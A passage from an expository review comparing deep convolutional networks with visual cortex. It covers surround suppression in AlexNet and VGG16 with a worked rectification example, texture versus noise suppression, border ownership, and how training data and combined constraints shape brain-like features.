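A V1 neuron's response to a pattern often falls when the pattern extends into the surrounding area. Neuroscientists call this surround suppression, and many attribute it to feedback or to connections between neighbouring neurons. Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, looked for it in AlexNet and VGG16, which have neither. They also left out AlexNet's local normalization.

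The centre of each unit's receptive field was defined as the smallest circle of stripes that produced at least 95% of the unit's maximum response to stripes of any size, and the surround as the rest of the receptive field. In most layers, units were on average most suppressed when the stripes in the surround had the same orientation as those in the centre, as in V1. Networks with random weights didn't show this pattern, so it depends on training and not on the architecture alone.

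In the later layers of VGG16, the most suppressive surround also changed to match the centre when the centre no longer had the unit's preferred orientation. Pan and colleagues explain this with a two-layer model. Suppose unit A gives 1 when pattern A is in the centre and −0.8 when it is in the surround, and unit B does the same for pattern B. An output unit then adds A's rectified response to half of B's.

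| Centre | Surround | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Blank | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A | B | 1 | −0.8 → 0 | 1 |
| B | Blank | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | A | −0.8 → 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The output unit prefers pattern A, but the most suppressive surround is whichever pattern is in the centre. Rectification makes this possible because a unit already at zero cannot reduce the output any further. The effect was weaker in AlexNet, perhaps because it has fewer layers.

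Surround suppression differs between texture and stripes. As an image grows beyond the centre of the receptive field, V2 neurons show less suppression for naturalistic texture than for spectrally matched noise. Models based on the similarity between centre and surround don't predict this. Pan and colleagues found the same difference in most network layers, but not in AlexNet's first or VGG16's fourth. (They state the reverse in one sentence of their results, but report stronger suppression for noise in the section heading, figure caption and discussion.) They suggest that networks learn to suppress noise because it contains no information about an object's class.

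The study's choice of images may have exaggerated the difference. For each unit, it used the five textures with the highest modulation index, meaning those for which the response to noise was lowest relative to the response to texture. If it calculated the index from full-size images, this choice alone would make responses to noise look weaker at large sizes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two early layers went through the same selection and didn't show the effect. Repeating the test with textures chosen from separate samples would show how much of the difference remains.

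In V1, surrounding patches suppress the response most when they are in line with the centre's stripes, but their position made little difference in the networks. V1 neurons also respond best to larger patterns when contrast is low, but only one VGG16 layer showed this reliably. Pan and colleagues think that normalization could help networks reproduce the contrast effect. If so, that mismatch would come from a missing kind of inhibition rather than missing feedback.

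Suppression by a matching surround and weaker suppression for texture can both arise without feedback, so neither is good evidence that a network needs feedback to resemble the cortex. Feedback is also hard to separate from depth, because a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with more layers. Persistence is a clearer difference. Neurons keep a border ownership preference after the rest of the square disappears, but a feedforward classifier can't, because it keeps no trace of the previous image.

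### Task and visual experience

Networks trained on ImageNet learn from still, flat, labelled photographs, while animals see moving scenes, usually with two eyes, and keep shifting their gaze. When an object moves, the parts of its surface move together and cover or uncover the background at its boundary. Two eyes provide a similar cue, because each sees slightly more of the background on one side of the object. An animal could use these cues to learn which edges in a still image belong to objects, even where colour and texture barely change.

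A classifier trained on photographs may develop high-low frequency detectors partly because it has to learn from cues such as background blur. If so, a network trained only on images that are sharp throughout should have fewer of them. But photographic blur is unlikely to be the only cause, since Ding and colleagues found somewhat similar neurons in mice, which don't learn to see from photographs.

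PredNet provides some evidence that motion matters. Its share of border ownership units fell to chance level when Ye and colleagues retrained it on sequences of identical frames. But this also made the task much easier, because the network could predict the next frame by copying the last one. None of the studies discussed here varied binocular vision or gaze while keeping the rest of the training the same.

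Training without labels has had mixed effects on texture bias. Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, were no less texture-biased than networks trained on labels with the same image alterations, so labels don't seem to be the main cause of the bias. SimCLR is also a poor model of an animal's experience, because it still learns from random crops of photographs, and random cropping favours texture.

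In Margalit and colleagues' spatially constrained networks, training without labels produced smoother maps than training with them, especially in a late layer. The smoothness of the late layer's map of face selectivity was 0.44 without labels and 0.09 with them, while the values for the early layer's orientation map were 0.71 and 0.56. Training on either of two large sets of natural images produced realistic maps in both layers, but training on noise or simple hand-made patterns produced only the V1-like maps in the early layer. A network's resemblance to V1 is therefore weak evidence that it had the right visual experience.

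CORnet-S gives a further reason to focus on training images. Despite its brain-inspired design, it was about as texture-biased as an ordinary ResNet-50 in Hermann and colleagues' tests. Training on repainted images gave ResNet-50 a strong shape bias without any change to its architecture. But CORnet-S differs from ResNet-50 in several ways, so one feature of its design might have reduced the bias while another increased it. The correlations that de Paolis and colleagues found across twelve networks can't separate such effects either, because their study didn't change any constraint.

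### Constraints that work only in combination

Changing one constraint at a time could miss effects that depend on two together. Margalit and colleagues' full model averaged 1.2 category-selective patches by their count. A version trained on labels averaged 0, and a version with a stricter spatial rule, which tied similarity to absolute distance, averaged 0.08. At this setting, the patches needed both learning without labels and the more flexible spatial rule.

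The comparison isn't quite even, because the same α may constrain a network less when its task error is larger. Still, it gives a reason not to dismiss a constraint just because it has no effect on an ordinary classifier. For example, competition between neurons might do little for boundary units in a network trained on still photographs but matter more in one trained on moving scenes, where motion shows which edges belong to objects. Testing this would take four networks, two trained on still photographs and two on moving scenes, with competition added to one of each pair.
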